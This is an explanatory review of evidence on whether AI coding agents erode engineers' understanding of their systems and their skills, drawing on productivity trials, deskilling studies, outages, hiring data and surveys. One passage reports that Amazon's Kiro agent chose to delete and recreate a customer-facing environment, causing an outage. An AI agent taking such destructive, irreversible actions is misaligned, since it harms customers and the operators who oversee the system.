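None of these studies assigned AI at random, so developers who chose to use it may have differed from the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who knew their systems unusually well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

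The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. At the time, it suggested that people who already understood a system had little to gain from an assistant that didn't. It doesn't show whether using AI made them understand the system less. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on developers' impressions.

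METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call these figures unreliable and say the true gain is probably larger.

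The main problem for METR (2026) was finding developers willing to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Each would have counted as a 90% time saving, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. Another developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

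This reluctance is weak evidence that developers had lost the ability to work without AI. One of them compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, but people who prefer a car can usually still walk. The reluctance also makes lost understanding harder to study, because researchers need a group that works without AI for long enough to show a difference.

METR later compared two models in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how well participants would have done without it.

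### Teams that do not read their code

AI developers have early access to the best agents, so they are a natural place to look for unread code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Throughout the period studied, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it.

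The review rate was much lower, falling below 30%, for contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents do not explain the whole difference. These figures do not cover the laboratories' most important code, which is private.

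OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a team that largely stopped reading its code. The team began an internal product in August 2025 under a rule that no person would write any code. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code, several hundred users inside the company and some outside testers. Three engineers, later seven, had directed OpenAI's Codex agent through about 1,500 pull requests. At the stated rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read roughly 2,300 lines a day to keep up.

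Lopopolo writes that people could review pull requests but did not have to, and that agents did almost all the reviewing. ZenML's summary of the project, *Zero Human-Written Code*, describes a stricter rule of no human code review. In both accounts, most of the code went into the product without a person having to read it.

The team instead checked the program's behavior and structure. The agent could start the application, operate it through a browser and compare the screen before and after a change. It could also search logs and measurements, so an engineer could ask it to make sure a service started in under 800 milliseconds. Automatic checks rejected any code that broke the team's rules about which layers of the program could depend on which. The engineers cared about these boundaries, as Parnas recommended, but left most decisions inside them to the agent.

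The method also made the team record its decisions in the repository, along with plans and design documents, because an agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head. These records should reduce intent debt, and a new engineer could read them too. Keeping them is one of the clearer ways that working with agents could preserve knowledge.

Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. The team then wrote one long instruction manual, which soon filled with outdated rules that the agent could not tell from current ones. They replaced the manual with a page of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and had an agent regularly search for documents that no longer matched the code.

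The agent also copied poor patterns already in the code, so they spread. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their preferences down as rules, and agents now look for violations and propose fixes. This works for problems somebody has already recognised, but a new kind of bad pattern could spread until a person noticed it. People who rarely read the code have fewer chances to notice.

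Lopopolo says the team does not know how coherent the design of a system built entirely by agents will remain over several years. The account comes from the company that sells Codex and includes no figures for faults or failures. It describes a favourable case, because the people who specified the product were still there and mistakes in an internal test version were easy to correct. A harder test would be to give the repository to engineers who had never met the team and ask them for a large change. Naur's group B failed that kind of test even though it had group A's documents and advice.

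*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, calls OpenAI's account very interesting but expresses doubt that such checks could replace everything an experienced developer contributes. It recommends using them to direct people's attention to where it matters most. That seems sensible, but somebody has to know which parts of the system need that attention.

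### Outages blamed on AI

The published explanations for several serious failures that commentators have blamed on AI mostly describe causes other than teams losing control of code that nobody had read. If teams were losing control in that way, it should eventually lead to serious failures.

In October 2025, a failure in one of Amazon's databases disrupted much of its cloud division, AWS. The software that automatically manages network addresses had a race condition, a defect in which the outcome depends on which of several processes finishes first. This erased the database's address for a whole region. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the cause Amazon published was this defect, not AI-written code. Hall adds that blaming every outage on a language model hides the mechanism that made the outage possible.

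An AI agent was directly involved in a smaller failure that December. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Reuters, the newspaper put the interruption at 13 hours. Amazon replied that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. The company blamed "user error" in setting access controls, "not AI", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

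The two explanations are compatible. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent made a bad decision, and the access settings let the agent carry it out. Amazon said any developer tool could cause such an incident, and it now requires a second person's approval for access to live systems. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second outage involved its AI tools.

Neither side described a team that could not understand its own code. The engineers may not have realised how much access the agent had, which would be a gap in their knowledge of the system. But they could have understood Cost Explorer perfectly and still had the same outage. Knight Capital's deployment error could also have happened to a team that understood its code.

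*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a software vendor's survey in which 81% of engineering leaders linked a recent incident to AI coding tools. Such links are hard to interpret when AI writes most of the code. If AI writes 90% of a company's code changes, and those changes are as risky as the rest, about 90% of outages from code changes will still involve AI-written code. To show that AI made outages more likely, a company would have to compare failure rates for similar changes written by AI and by people. To show that lost understanding was to blame, it would also need to know whether anyone had understood the faulty code, and whether understanding it would have helped them prevent or repair the failure.

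A run of outages at American companies and agencies in November 2026 revived the argument. Allen (2026), in the opinion article *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed executives for cutting experienced staff and relying on language models to write code. Reports on particular outages gave a different explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, writes that banks and the National Security Agency reportedly traced their failures to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, similarly describes technical staff rushing to install patches, some of which caused systems to fail.

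In these cases, AI may have contributed to the outages without writing any of the faulty code. Each time a flaw is found, the team has to change a part of its system that it might otherwise have left alone for years, and quickly predict what the change will affect. An AI that finds flaws faster than the team can study the affected code therefore adds to the team's cognitive debt, as Tavantzis and colleagues define it, even if everyone on the team knows as much as before.

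## Whether engineers lose skill and new experts are trained

An engineer who has to patch an unfamiliar part of a system in a hurry relies on domain expertise, which carries over from other systems. AI could make this expertise scarcer if experienced engineers lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would, or if too few beginners become experts. The best measurements of skill loss come from airline pilots and doctors.

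### Pilots who let the computer navigate

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with automated navigation. The researchers switched off various automatic systems and graded how well the pilots did the work themselves.

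The pilots' hand-flying skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, were mostly intact. Only two pilots said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that guides manual steering. Yet when the pilots flew that way towards the airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude in only 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot.

The pilots did worse at the thinking tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors. The others tended to lose track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

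Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of them followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, and five of those 12 had not checked the working altimeters.

The researchers tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so the study did not measure a decline. All 16 pilots reported thorough training in beacon navigation and no recent practice, so their skills had probably faded, but nobody knows by how much. Better evidence of decline comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but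 their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

Pilots may be able to keep their thinking skills by following what the computer does. In one study, an experimenter asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because they had got out of the habit of following the flight, or because they were more distractible.

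### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

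The study's finding about skill compares unassisted work before and after the AI arrived, which was not randomised. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised experiment because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, which determined by date whether the AI was on. That allows a fair comparison of days with and without AI once the centres had it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the before-and-after comparison as non-randomised and mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the finding.

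Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

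Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Given the margin of error, the true rate could still have fallen by about five points, nearly as much as in the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination units, and found that detection without AI did not decline over three years.

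Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That seems plausible, because the Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have lost their skill within three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse in attention can harm patients just as lost skill can, but it should be quicker to correct.

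### What carries over to engineers

No study seems to have measured skill decay in professional engineers directly, by testing the same people before and after a long period of working with AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes the evidence on generative AI's cognitive costs as young, small and largely correlational. It adds that evidence from earlier technologies mostly points against such costs.

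Journalists sometimes cite evidence about learning new skills as if it showed the loss of existing ones. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* says that reliance on AI degrades software engineers' abilities. But its evidence about engineers is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers used a library that was new to them. The experiment could show that they failed to gain skill with the library, but not that they lost skill they already had.

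Developers report practising some skills less when they program with AI. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (November 2026), they said that with AI they less often read documentation, stepped through code with a debugger, broke problems into smaller parts or talked problems through with colleagues. They reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs, so they may be fixing as many as before but getting less practice at doing it by hand.

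The pilots' results are worrying because coding agents take over the same kind of thinking, such as working out the next step and diagnosing faults. Anthropic expects remembering syntax to matter less as AI spreads, and regards debugging, reading code and understanding concepts as the most important skills for overseeing AI's work. If engineers resemble pilots, they need to practise these skills often. But unlike a pilot in a failing aircraft, engineers can usually look things up and take their time. The pilots had also relied on navigation computers for much of their careers, while coding agents became common only recently.

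Colonoscopy is more like code review, because both involve searching mostly normal material for an occasional fault. If the Polish result was caused by reduced attention, a reviewer who is used to AI marking suspicious lines may look less carefully at a change that the AI hasn't checked. A team could test for this by planting known faults in such changes.

Accountants may be a closer match to programmers than pilots or doctors are. According to Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody can say how quickly programmers would forget their skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimated rates of forgetting from data in four fields, and the fastest rate was about 25 times the slowest.

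### Infobip's interns

Even if experienced engineers keep their skills, they eventually retire and have to be replaced. The software company Infobip has run an engineering internship since 2022, with 225 interns in eight cohorts. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 96 former interns, those from later cohorts said they had learned less than those from earlier ones. The interns rated their own skills, and Infobip did not test them.

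| Average self-rated growth | Interned up to summer 2023 | Interned from winter 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | 2.50 | 1.56 | −38% |
| Teamwork | 2.51 | 1.69 | −33% |
| Problem-solving | 2.21 | 1.52 | −31% |
| Personal excellence | 2.67 | 1.85 | −31% |

Technical growth differed most between the winter 2023 cohort, which averaged 2.89, and the summer 2025 cohort, which averaged 0.69. None of the earlier cohort had used AI heavily, compared with 54% of the later one. Tereza Jurić, an engineer who helps run the programme, thinks AI removed the struggle that interns learn from. She doubts that the programme got worse, because mentors' ratings stayed stable and satisfaction rose.

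A simpler explanation is that the earlier interns had more time to grow. The survey seems to have measured growth up to the day people answered it, not up to the end of the internship, so someone from the winter 2023 cohort would have had about two and a half more years to improve. The table fits this explanation, because the gaps in teamwork and personal excellence are almost as large as the gap in technical skills, and it isn't obvious why AI would hold those back so much.

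Jurić also compared two of the ten interns in the winter 2026 cohort, which avoids the problem of timing. Both used AI every day and turned to it first when they were stuck. One, who made sure they understood the generated code and asked follow-up questions, grew by three points, the most in the cohort. The other accepted the code with little review and did not grow. The comparison fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but it covers only two people, and the first may simply have been more curious and quicker to learn.

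### Fewer junior developers

Interns become experts only if someone hires them afterward. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites records from the American payroll company ADP showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% lower in September 2025 than in late 2022. Atlassian, which sells software to engineering teams, says that at large technology companies and startups, the share of hires with a year or less of experience has halved since before the pandemic.

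AI is only one possible cause. American interest rates rose steeply from 2022, which made growth more expensive to finance. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. A change in US tax law made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it at once. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists all three explanations. It adds that studies that account for differences between firms find that AI has had an effect only recently, if at all.

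The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Employment began to fall around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI could do little of a junior developer's job. AI might still explain why the fall continued as the tools improved.

Junior employment has fallen relative to senior employment, and a general hiring freeze could produce this pattern. If companies hired nobody and dismissed nobody, every developer aged 22 to 25 would leave that age group within four years, while the number of older developers would at first hardly change. This weakens one argument for blaming AI, which is that higher interest rates should affect developers of all ages.

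*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that used payroll data on 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours after two years. However, employers can hire fewer beginners without changing their current employees' pay or hours.

The ADP figures also end before coding agents improved in late 2025, so they are weak evidence about the effect of current tools. Beginners who can't find work don't gain experience, whatever the cause. Hiring should recover if money was the problem, but AI could give companies a lasting reason to hire fewer juniors.

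### Who pays to train a beginner

Companies could hire too few beginners even if they expect to need experts later. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, calls this a "skill pipeline problem". The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who distinguished training useful to only one employer from training useful to many. A company that teaches general skills may lose the benefit when the employee moves to a competitor, so it has little reason to pay for the training. Junior developers have offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple but useful work while they learned.

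An example with invented figures shows what happens when AI does that work. Suppose a junior developer costs a company $100,000 a year, including the time of the colleagues who teach them, and does routine work worth $90,000 a year. The company then loses $20,000 over two years of training. After that, the developer's work is worth $20,000 a year more than their salary, so the company recovers the loss if they stay a third year.

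If an agent could do the same routine work for $20,000 a year, the junior's work would save the company only that amount, and two years of training would cost $160,000. The developer would have to stay eight more years for the company to recover that cost, and few companies could count on that. Each company would do better to hire experts whom others had trained, but if they all did so, there would eventually be too few to hire.

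This problem is more serious for domain expertise than for system understanding. A good grasp of databases is valuable to almost any employer, whereas knowledge of how one insurer calculates refunds is worth little elsewhere, so the insurer can expect to keep most of the benefit of teaching it. The US Navy had a stronger reason to keep paying submarine designers during a gap in the work, because few other employers could use their skills.

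Juniors could accept lower pay, study for longer at their own expense or agree to stay for several years. The first two options would exclude people who can't afford them, and developers may not want to commit for long. Companies may also need fewer experts because AI will do senior work too, in which case training fewer people would not be a mistake.

### Whether AI can speed up training

AI could also make training cheaper. In the example, if a junior reached full competence in one year instead of two, training would cost $80,000 and the company would recover that cost in four years. Juniors might learn faster if AI explained things whenever they were stuck, and if they spent their first year on design and diagnosis instead of routine code. The economists Autor and Thompson argue that when automation removes the least expert tasks from a job, the remaining work demands more expertise. Beginners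 would then have harder problems to learn from, but they may not be able to solve them without doing easier ones first.

The best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice support agents by roughly 30%. Agents who had used it kept some of their gains during outages, so they had probably learned from its suggestions. This finding may not carry over to developers, because they have to adapt a design to each system, while support agents can reuse a good reply almost word for word.

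*The enrichment paradox* describes an experiment in which students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers avoided this loss. The experiment shows that an AI tutor can be designed not to harm learning, but not that it teaches faster than ordinary study.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study tested whether beginners would keep what they gained from AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found larger polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and in 39.5% with it. After they stopped using it, the figure was 36.3%, but this was not clearly better than the rate before AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the doctors performed few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The AI also only marked suspicious places, without explaining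 them.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that help developers learn while they work. It offers design ideas and a research agenda, but no evidence that developers learn more. Some medical researchers are concerned about "never-skilling", in which beginners never acquire a skill because AI always supplies it. They propose that trainees first build competence without AI, then learn when to distrust it, and only then use it under supervision. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling from medical training.

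A company that follows their advice has to pay juniors to do by hand what an agent could do for less, which worsens the cost problem. If it gives juniors agents from the first day instead, it saves that money but may not find out for years whether the juniors can diagnose a fault that the agents cannot.

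## What practitioners report and the measures they propose

Some developers report that they already struggle to diagnose faults in code that an agent wrote. Tavantzis and colleagues gathered such reports in their review of 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026. Of these sources, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies, including software vendors.

Practitioners report that a loss of understanding usually stays hidden while the code works and its tests pass. Teams notice it when somebody has to change the code, explain it or repair it during an outage. Developers then find that they can't explain a function they merged themselves, or that the system doesn't behave as they thought. Some start to avoid parts of the system they no longer trust.

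Most of the reported causes reduce the time people spend thinking about the code. Agents produce code faster than people can absorb it, deadlines push teams to accept it, and its polished look makes reviewers less critical. One author adds that when a senior engineer leaves, some of their understanding survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, whereas what an agent worked out is lost when its session ends unless somebody saved it.

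Practitioners report slower debugging, more fragile systems and a growing dependence on the few people who still know the system well. One writes that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Tavantzis and colleagues also suggest that the loss of understanding reinforces itself, because developers who no longer understand their system can't judge an agent's next proposal, so they accept it and understand even less. Nobody has yet followed developers for long enough to test this.

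The review can't show how common these problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", and kept only sources that discussed the problem in some depth. Developers who understand their AI-written code have little reason to write about cognitive debt. The people who wrote the sources also read one another's work. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after a widely read blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review. The researchers left out articles that only repeated that post, and they chose not to count how often each complaint appeared.

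### Surveys and discussions

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by recruiting people who use AI, whether or not they have complained about it. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants, and the second had 101, including 95 from the first.

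In the second survey, 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more. Of six activities, only reviewing took more time on average, and the increase was slight. Among people who answered both surveys, work shifted from designing, writing and refactoring towards reviewing, testing and debugging. The share of participants who ranked maintainability as their greatest concern about AI rose from 3% to 19%.

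Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues found that people know code better when they write it themselves, so spending less time writing code could mean understanding it less. But Vella and Blincoe asked participants how they thought their time had changed and did not measure their understanding. They also asked about effects on skills but did not report those answers in this article. They recruited partly through their own networks, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. Both surveys took place before coding agents became common.

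*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a 90-minute session at a German software conference in July 2026, where 22 participants discussed lost understanding. One said that people now ask an AI instead of a colleague, so colleagues no longer pass on their experience to each other. The researchers add a problem they call "fly-by approval". If an agent keeps asking for permission, people start to agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

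Another participant was happy not to know what was inside a component, as long as it was contained and its properties could be measured from outside. This position is close to Parnas's. These views come from a single discussion among people with a special interest in software design. Of the 18 who described their jobs, 12 were academics.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and held 53 interviews. Some feared losing the skills they needed to check the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while others said it let them work in areas they would previously have left to specialists. The study recorded their impressions of a product their employer sells and did not test what they understood.

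### Surveys by companies that sell tools

Stokel-Walker reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, carried out for Undo in July and August 2026. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. They also said that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said that releases were no faster than before AI.

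The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools that record a running program so that engineers can replay what went wrong, as Deslandes explains in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried* (2026). The company therefore gains if customers believe they have trouble debugging AI-generated code.

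Managers estimated the 35%, but they can't see which changes their engineers have understood. Teams shipped code they didn't fully understand long before AI, so both the 35% and the debugging hours are hard to interpret without figures for the same teams before they adopted it. Stokel-Walker may be right that engineers spend so long debugging largely because they ship code they don't fully understand, but two averages from one survey can't show this.

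Other vendors have published similar surveys. Qodo, which sells AI tools for reviewing code, commissioned one of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders. The percentage in the title of its report, *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, is the share of organisations that had at least one AI-related failure in production. Like other counts of AI-linked failures, it is a poor measure of how well engineers understand their systems.

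For *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live systems, surveyed 200 leaders responsible for keeping software running. SecurityBrief UK reports, apparently from the same survey, that 54% of fixes for serious incidents depend on "tribal knowledge", meaning what experienced staff happen to know. If that is right, many companies still have people who understand their systems, but would struggle if those people left.

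### First-hand accounts

In a February post, Simon Willison (2026) describes experimenting with asking agents for entire features without reviewing the code. He writes that this worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects. He no longer had a firm idea of what they could do or how they worked. Each new feature became harder to think about, until he couldn't decide confidently what to build next.

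Willison had chosen the features himself, and no colleague had left, so his is a clear case of a codebase growing faster than its developer's understanding of it. It also shows that losing understanding can affect decisions about what a product should do, as well as repairs. But he had deliberately stopped reviewing the code, so his experience may not apply to people who read what their agents write.

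Sylvain Kalache works for Rootly, which sells incident-management software. In a conversation described in Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), he and his host acted out an outage. When software fails, engineers often look up who last changed the broken code and ask that person for help. Kalache pointed out that engineers can still find a name in version control, but that person may have prompted an AI and not know what it wrote. He had already warned in *From Vibes to Outages* (2025) that developers were becoming less familiar with their own code. The outage was imaginary, so it explains how the problem could arise but is not evidence that it has.

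Engineers may also lose their understanding of a system if AI handles its routine failures. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a discussion by Uptime Labs, suggests that people may increasingly deal only with rare, ambiguous failures with serious consequences. Uptime Labs has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells incident simulations, but Bainbridge made essentially the same argument about plant operators.

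An Amazon engineer, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that people relied on AI so heavily that they essentially stopped reviewing code. At the company He and colleagues studied, about two thirds of changes still had a human review in April 2026, so the engineer's description does not fit every company.

Other developers say AI helps them understand more. For *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 57 people at one technology company in May 2025. Respondents named understanding code and generating code among the main benefits of AI. The researchers work for IBM, which sells coding assistants, and they did not test whether respondents had understood the code correctly.

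Some of Vella and Blincoe's participants used AI to work in unfamiliar programming languages. One said the AI's answers were often wrong but close enough to show what to look up next. People in the conference discussion had used AI to reconstruct the design of legacy systems, and several said writing instructions for agents had taught them to specify things more precisely.

These reports are compatible with Willison's. Developers who ask an AI about existing code may come to understand more of their system, while Willison was adding code he hadn't read, and the same developer could do both.

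### Deciding what to understand

All the proposed remedies take time, so a team has to choose where to use them. In *Interactive explanations*, Willison argues that it often doesn't matter if developers lose track of how simple code works, such as a routine that fetches database records and puts them in a standard format, because they can try it out and make a good guess. It matters much more if they no longer understand the core of the application.

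Participants in a discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues wanted closer human oversight of decisions that were uncertain and hard to reverse. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says people should understand logins, payments, data deletion and database changes particularly well.

This advice is sensible, but a team needs some understanding of its system to know which parts are dangerous. Probably no one would have listed Knight Capital's unused trading code as dangerous.

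Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies of whether the proposed measures work. Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with other purposes.

### Smaller changes

One practitioner's rule is never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mario Zechner, who similarly recommends a daily limit on generated code. Small changes give the reviewer less to keep in mind, and the team can undo each one separately if it causes trouble.

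A team that merges only the code it can review properly gives up some of the speed that agents offer. Suppose five developers can each review 400 lines a day properly, while their agents could write 10,000 lines a day in total. The team would merge 2,000 lines a day and give up the other 8,000. It may not lose much finished software, however, since far more code led to only slightly more releases in Demirer and colleagues' study.

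In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted changes one file at a time understood their programs better, but they may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

Small changes don't help if nobody reads them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most pull requests were small, but many had no human review. A reviewer can also understand each of twenty small changes and still miss that together they put the refund rules in three different places.

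### Explaining a change before merging it

Some practitioners want developers to explain each change before they merge it, including what it normally does, how it could fail, and why they chose this approach. In one version, an agent quizzes the developer about the generated code and blocks the change until they can explain it.

The check takes time on every change, and a developer in a hurry can ask an AI for the answers. Reviewers would also have to ask for reasons more often than many do now. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanations.

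*Agents That Teach* describes checks that researchers have built for learners, including some that require people to explain generated code before they can accept it. Learners have more to gain from an explanation than experts in a familiar field do, so results from learners may not apply to professional teams.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether people learn more when they expect a test. But an explanation check is stricter than Shen and Tamkin's quiz, because developers can't continue until they pass it. A company could test the check by requiring explanations from randomly chosen teams and, months later, asking all its developers to predict the effects of changes to their code.

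Teams can reduce the work by checking only a sample. One practitioner suggests a quarterly audit in which the team picks AI-written files that change often and checks whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using the results to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't understand.

### Written decision records

A decision record is a short note on what a team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. In the earlier example of an insurer's refunds, the record might state that the contract counts every year as 365 days. The next maintainer would then know that the extra £2 was intended.

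Somebody has to write these records and keep them current, or people and agents may follow outdated rules, as they did on the B61 bomb and in Lopopolo's team at OpenAI. Storey reports that some practitioners consider this a waste of effort because they think a team can reconstruct what it needs later, but the insurer's maintainer could not have done that from the code alone.

AI agents can make decision records easier to write. Participants in a discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues said that writing them was one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. The records also help the agents, which otherwise don't retain earlier decisions between sessions. One participant's organisation nevertheless lets only people edit the document that sets its basic technical rules.

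Storey warns that if AI writes the documentation as well as the code, the team appears to understand the system without having done the work needed to understand it. This makes cognitive debt harder to detect, because a manager who sees complete documentation may assume that somebody knows what is in it. An accurate AI-written record can still help later maintainers, so it may reduce intent debt while hiding cognitive debt. The record is most likely to be accurate if the agent writes it when the team makes the decision, because an agent that has to explain old code may invent a plausible reason.

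Tavantzis and colleagues suggest testing whether access to the builders' own reasons helps people and agents change software. Of the studies described earlier, the one by Sas and colleagues comes closest to such a test, but it used reconstructed documents, so it could not show what the builders' own reasons would have added.

### Walkthroughs and rotation

Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers take code they did not write and explain it to their colleagues. To do so, they have to work out how the code fits together, and their colleagues can correct them or ask about parts they skipped. A one-hour walkthrough each week takes 2.5% of each participant's 40-hour week, plus preparation.

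In *Linear walkthroughs*, Willison describes a version that takes less effort, in which an agent writes a guided tour of code the developer has forgotten or never read. The developer gets an explanation but doesn't have to produce one. Another practitioner considers such explanations a useful starting point that can't replace the team's own judgment.

In the experiments described earlier, neither the project map that Chou and colleagues tested nor the explanations that some students requested in Balepur and colleagues' study clearly improved comprehension. The experiments did not test walkthroughs in which people explain the code to one another.

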